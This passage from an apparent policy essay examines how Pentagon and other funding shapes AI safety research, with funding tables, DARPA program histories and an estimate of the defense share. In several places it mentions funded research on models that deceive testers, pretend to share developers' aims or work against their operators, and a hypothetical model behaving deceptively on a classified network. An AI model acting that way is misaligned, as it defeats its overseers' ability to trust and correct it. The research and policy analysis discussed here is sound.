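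Better evidence on that comes from the 1980s. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years. Its three showpieces were an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy. The National Research Council gives yearly figures for federal AI research that can be used to calculate the overall defense share.

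| Federal funding for AI research | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $106 million | $274 million |
| Share spent on applied research | 58% | 69% |
| Defense share of applied research | 92% | 95% |
| Defense share of basic research | 73% | 59% |
| Defense share of the total | 84% | 84% |

Defense money shifted the balance of the field toward applied research, which grew fastest, as Forman would expect. But basic research also nearly doubled, from $44 million to $86 million, partly because civilian agencies were expanding too. They provided more than half of that increase.

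DARPA also influenced how researchers worked. From the mid-1980s, its speech recognition program ran yearly evaluations on shared tasks. Every group quickly adopted whatever technique had done best. This helped produce commercial products but may also have narrowed the range of ideas researchers tried. A Pentagon benchmark for AI safety could have the same effects.

### What the Pentagon asks researchers for

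In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) looked at more recent calls for proposals. They downloaded 46,175 funding calls from the government's grants website and kept those from the Pentagon, which left 7,187 documents issued from 2007 to 2023. They used software to search the collection, find programs that recur each year and sort passages by theme, then read a selection closely.

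Researchers found that calls for basic research often steer applicants toward military uses. The 2024 call for one prestigious faculty fellowship invites "blue sky" research with no specific applications in mind, but requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs. In 2016, the fellowship's neuroscience topic covered helping soldiers cope with sleep loss and information overload, and developing brain-machine links to help people recover from brain injuries. In later calls, most of the topic was about AI, and the links were for connecting soldiers to AI systems.

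The calls' tone on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, also changed. In 2018, one call criticized its "crippling fragility", and several prohibited its use. By 2021, another predicted that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years, but acknowledged that deep learning offered few guarantees about how a system would behave. Widder and colleagues use the term "one small problem" caveat for this pattern, in which a call praises a technology, acknowledges that it doesn't yet work under realistic conditions, and offers money to fix that.

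Many of these small problems are safety problems, so paying to fix them could help civilians too. But the call for proposals presents the flaw as an obstacle to using the system. A researcher who concluded that the military shouldn't use it at all would have trouble fitting that conclusion into the proposal.

Researchers also influenced the military. Techniques appeared in the calls soon after they became popular among academics, so Widder and colleagues describe the military and the researchers as enlisting each other. They acknowledge that they interpreted selected documents without measuring how common each pattern was, and that they studied what the Pentagon asked for, not what it funded or what scientists then did. A professor can add a paragraph about the battlefield to a grant proposal and continue the same research. Haigh suspects that the founders of AI did roughly this, calling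 them "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. One of them, Marvin Minsky, reportedly claimed that defense money was less intellectually corrosive than money from the Commerce Department, which now houses CAISI, would have been.

### The price of changing a scientist's subject

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to change what scientists study. It uses data on how scientists responded when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds American medical research, offered grants for topics the NIH had chosen. Moving a scientist to a slightly different topic took a substantial amount of money. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a shift of one standard deviation, a small difference in practice, took about four times the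 usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract leaves out this figure, so it is best treated as rough.

At that price, a program that spent $20 million a year could get about 20 established scientists to shift their research slightly, which suggests that funders can't easily redirect a mature field. But medical researchers may have laboratories, animals and long-running studies tied to one topic, while someone who studies language models mostly needs computing power and can change topics more easily. A new graduate student gives up almost nothing by choosing a different topic. Because safety research is a young field, a funder may influence it most by deciding which students to support. Funders shaped physics partly this way after World War II, when, according to Kaiser, the number of new physics PhDs grew twice as fast as the number in all other fields combined.

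Myers also found that targeted grants may be worth their extra cost because they attract more productive scientists. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to start research on a neglected danger, whether a charity or DARPA funds it.

The way the Pentagon words its offer matters too. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) studied an Air Force program for small companies that ran two kinds of competition at once. In conventional competitions, officials specified the technology they wanted, such as a way to "Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials" (Microeconomic Insights, *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*). In open competitions, which began in 2018, companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might use.

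The study compared companies that narrowly won an award with similar ones that narrowly lost. Open awards led to more commercial innovation and more military use of the technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology, but they made companies more likely to stay locked into the program. The study covered small businesses, so its results may not apply to university labs. Still, the results suggest that a defense program for AI safety would help civilians more if researchers could choose the problem, and that a narrow program might mostly create a group of regular contractors.

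### Who pays for AI safety research

Nobody keeps a complete account of safety funding. The Washington think tank SCSP (2024) found that overall federal spending on AI research was hard to track because agencies don't report it in a standard, timely or accurate way. Safety spending is even harder to track because it's unclear which programs count as safety research, such as one on reliable drones. The amounts below come from the funders' own announcements and cover different periods.

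| Who pays | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Labs' own safety teams | Not published | Training methods, interpretability, monitoring, tests of dangerous abilities |
| Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) | About $40 million planned for one round of grants in 2025 | Mostly misalignment, including models that deceive testers |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million for 27 projects, announced in early 2025 | The basic science of AI safety |
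| UK institute's Alignment Project | £15 million at its launch in July 2025, and £27 million by February 2026 | Misalignment and control |
| National Science Foundation | $20 million across two rounds from 2023, partly from philanthropists | Guarantees that learning systems behave safely |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2024, under its old name | Testing and standards |
| DARPA | No published total for safety | Robustness, explanation, guarantees of performance |

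Philanthropists and the British government focus most clearly on misalignment. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for proposals listed 21 research areas, including models that only pretend to share their developers' aims and ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators. The British government's program funds similar work.

These funders have ties to the labs and the military. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have contributed to the Alignment Project, and Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences, used to chair a Pentagon advisory board on innovation. Despite these ties, misalignment is still among the topics they fund.

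The labs' own safety teams are probably the largest part of the field, and their leaders can change priorities without telling anyone. In the best-known example, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a team studying how to control AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, more than a year before it signed its agreement with the Pentagon. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Commercial pressure can evidently weaken safety research even when no defense customer is involved.

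NSF's problems are political. The Brennan Center's *The Cost of the Trump Administration’s Attacks on Research Funding* (2026) reports that NSF's grantmaking had slowed drastically since the start of the fiscal year, and that the administration removed every member of its board in late April 2026. After the Mansfield Amendment, by contrast, the government requested a larger NSF budget so that the agency could take over good projects the military had dropped. If civilian grants shrink, the Pentagon's share of research funding rises even if its spending stays the same. That would make researchers more dependent on defense money, but it would count as capture only if the labs or the Pentagon had sought the cuts.

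### A DARPA program for interpretability and control

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommended a new research program under DARPA's leadership, with CAISI and NSF as partners. It would cover three subjects:

- interpretability, or working out how a model arrives at its answers
- control, or keeping a model within limits even if it can't be trusted
- adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs that someone has designed to fool the model

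The plan's reasoning was partly military. Even the developers of advanced models don't fully understand how they work, so the models' behavior is hard to predict, which makes them difficult to use in defense and other areas where lives are at stake. Khlaaf and West would recognize the concern about reliability. But interpretability and control are also central to research on misalignment, so the Trump administration was recommending such research while otherwise stressing "demonstrable" risks.

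This counts against the prediction that a closed alliance would neglect misalignment, and it supports the view that defense ties can help. The support is limited because the plan gave the program no budget or start date. The plan also doesn't explain why a military agency should lead instead of NSF. DARPA has funded AI research since the 1960s and has a good record with difficult technical projects, including HACMS, so officials could have chosen it without being captured. The choice still matters because whoever leads the program will decide what counts as success.

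DARPA's programs are a better guide to how it might use the money, and the agency was already working on much of this before the labs signed their 2025 contracts. It started a program on explainable AI in 2017 and one on defending models against deceptive inputs in 2019. Its In the Moment program, started in 2022, studies whether an algorithm can make decisions about battlefield casualties the way a trusted expert would. DARPA calls this alignment, meaning agreement with the judgment of particular military decision-makers. That is a much narrower goal than keeping a powerful model from pursuing aims of its own.

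Later programs have similar aims. AI Quantified looks for mathematical ways to guarantee what a model can do, and SABER pays for teams that attack the military's AI systems to find weaknesses. Since the Action Plan, DARPA has sought proposals for CLARA, which combines machine learning with automated logic so that people can check how a system reached a conclusion. These programs address unreliability and outside attack more directly than misalignment, and none studies surveillance or the concentration of power.

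### Estimating the defense share

The published amounts allow a rough estimate of how much safety research depends on defense money. For civilian funding, the estimate assumes that Coefficient Giving spends $40 million a year on technical safety and Schmidt Sciences spends $10 million. It also assumes that the £27 million for the Alignment Project, about $36 million, is spread over two years, and NSF's $20 million over four. With $10 million for CAISI, the civilian funders in the table provide a total of $83 million a year.

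The Pentagon's spending on AI safety is much less certain. It requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in 2024, according to Widder and colleagues, but doesn't say how much of that was for safety. The calculation below uses safety shares of 1, 3 and 5 percent. It then adds the labs' safety spending, assuming they employ 500 safety researchers at $1 million each, including computing. No lab publishes either number.

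| Part of the Pentagon's AI request that counts as safety | Defense money per year | Defense share without the labs | Defense share with the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $18 million | 18% | 3% |
| 3% | $54 million | 39% | 8% |
| 5% | $90 million | 52% | 13% |

Outside the labs, the Pentagon could be a minor funder or the largest one, depending mostly on how broadly one defines safety. With the labs included, it is a minor funder in every case. Even the highest of these figures is far below the 84 percent of federal AI research that defense agencies paid for in the 1980s, although that share excludes private money.

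The estimate is sensitive to which funders are counted. It leaves out the British institute's own budget of about £66 million a year, some of which pays for tests of cyber and biological misuse. Adding all of it would cut the middle estimate that excludes the labs from 39 to 24 percent. OpenAI's nonprofit parent promised $25 billion in October 2025 for health and what it calls AI resilience, and even a small part of that would outweigh every other civilian funder in the table.

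Defense funding also varies widely by topic, which the total doesn't show. It probably pays for a good part of the work on robustness, since DARPA's programs focus on that. It pays for much less of the research on models that deceive their developers, and for almost none on surveillance. Researchers who want to study surveillance don't have many civilian funders either, since no funder in the table makes the topic a priority.

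### What researchers publish

If defense money were redirecting the field, the effect should eventually appear in published papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that about 2 percent of AI research from 2017 to 2022 was about safety, though the number of safety papers roughly quadrupled in that time. Its definition of safety was broad and included fairness, explanation and attacks on models.

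IAPS categorized 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found few or no papers in three areas: deliberately building misaligned models to study them, safety when many AI systems interact, and designing systems to be safe from the start. It also expected the companies to have little reason to do more work in these areas.

Both counts end before the summer of 2025, so they can't show whether the Pentagon contracts changed the labs' research. They do provide a baseline, because they show that the labs had gaps in their research before they became large military suppliers. Finding the same gaps in 2027 would not show that the Pentagon caused them.

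In early 2026, the government cut Anthropic off from most defense work and expanded its business with OpenAI, accidentally creating a good test of whether defense ties redirect research. If they do, OpenAI's safety papers should move toward cyberattack, robustness and obedience to operators, compared with Anthropic's. IAPS or someone else could sort both labs' papers from 2024 to 2027 into the same categories and compare them. If both labs moved toward cyber work by the same amount, the more likely cause would be that models had become better at hacking. The test would be imperfect because researchers change employers and the two labs have always had different interests. Adding Google DeepMind, and academic groups in countries where the Pentagon funds little, would help.

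### Research that stays secret

Classification makes any such count less reliable. A lab engineer who finds a way to make a model refuse fewer military requests may not be allowed to publish it, nor may a cleared researcher who discovers that a model behaves deceptively on a classified network. Public papers would then underrepresent the work that defense customers pay for. The field could even appear to be moving toward misalignment research just because researchers doing military work had stopped publishing.

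Universities reduce this problem by keeping most of their work open, but they don't eliminate it. Carnegie Mellon gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon, according to Widder and colleagues. Under its policy, researchers should normally be free to publish, but semi-autonomous units can do restricted military work, as can academic departments by exception. A count of only the computer science department's papers could miss the restricted work entirely.

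But secrecy can leave traces. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly guessed that American scientists were working on a bomb. Today someone could look for safety researchers who stop publishing after joining a lab's government team, or for job advertisements that ask for both a security clearance and experience in interpretability. Neither would prove that the lab had stopped studying other dangers, since it might have hired more people to do both kinds of work.

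Budgets would be more informative. The Pentagon could publish how much it spends on AI safety research each year, divided into a few broad topics, without revealing any results. The labs could do the same for their own teams. These figures would replace the least certain assumptions in the estimate above, and after a few years they would show whether money was moving from research on one danger to research on another.
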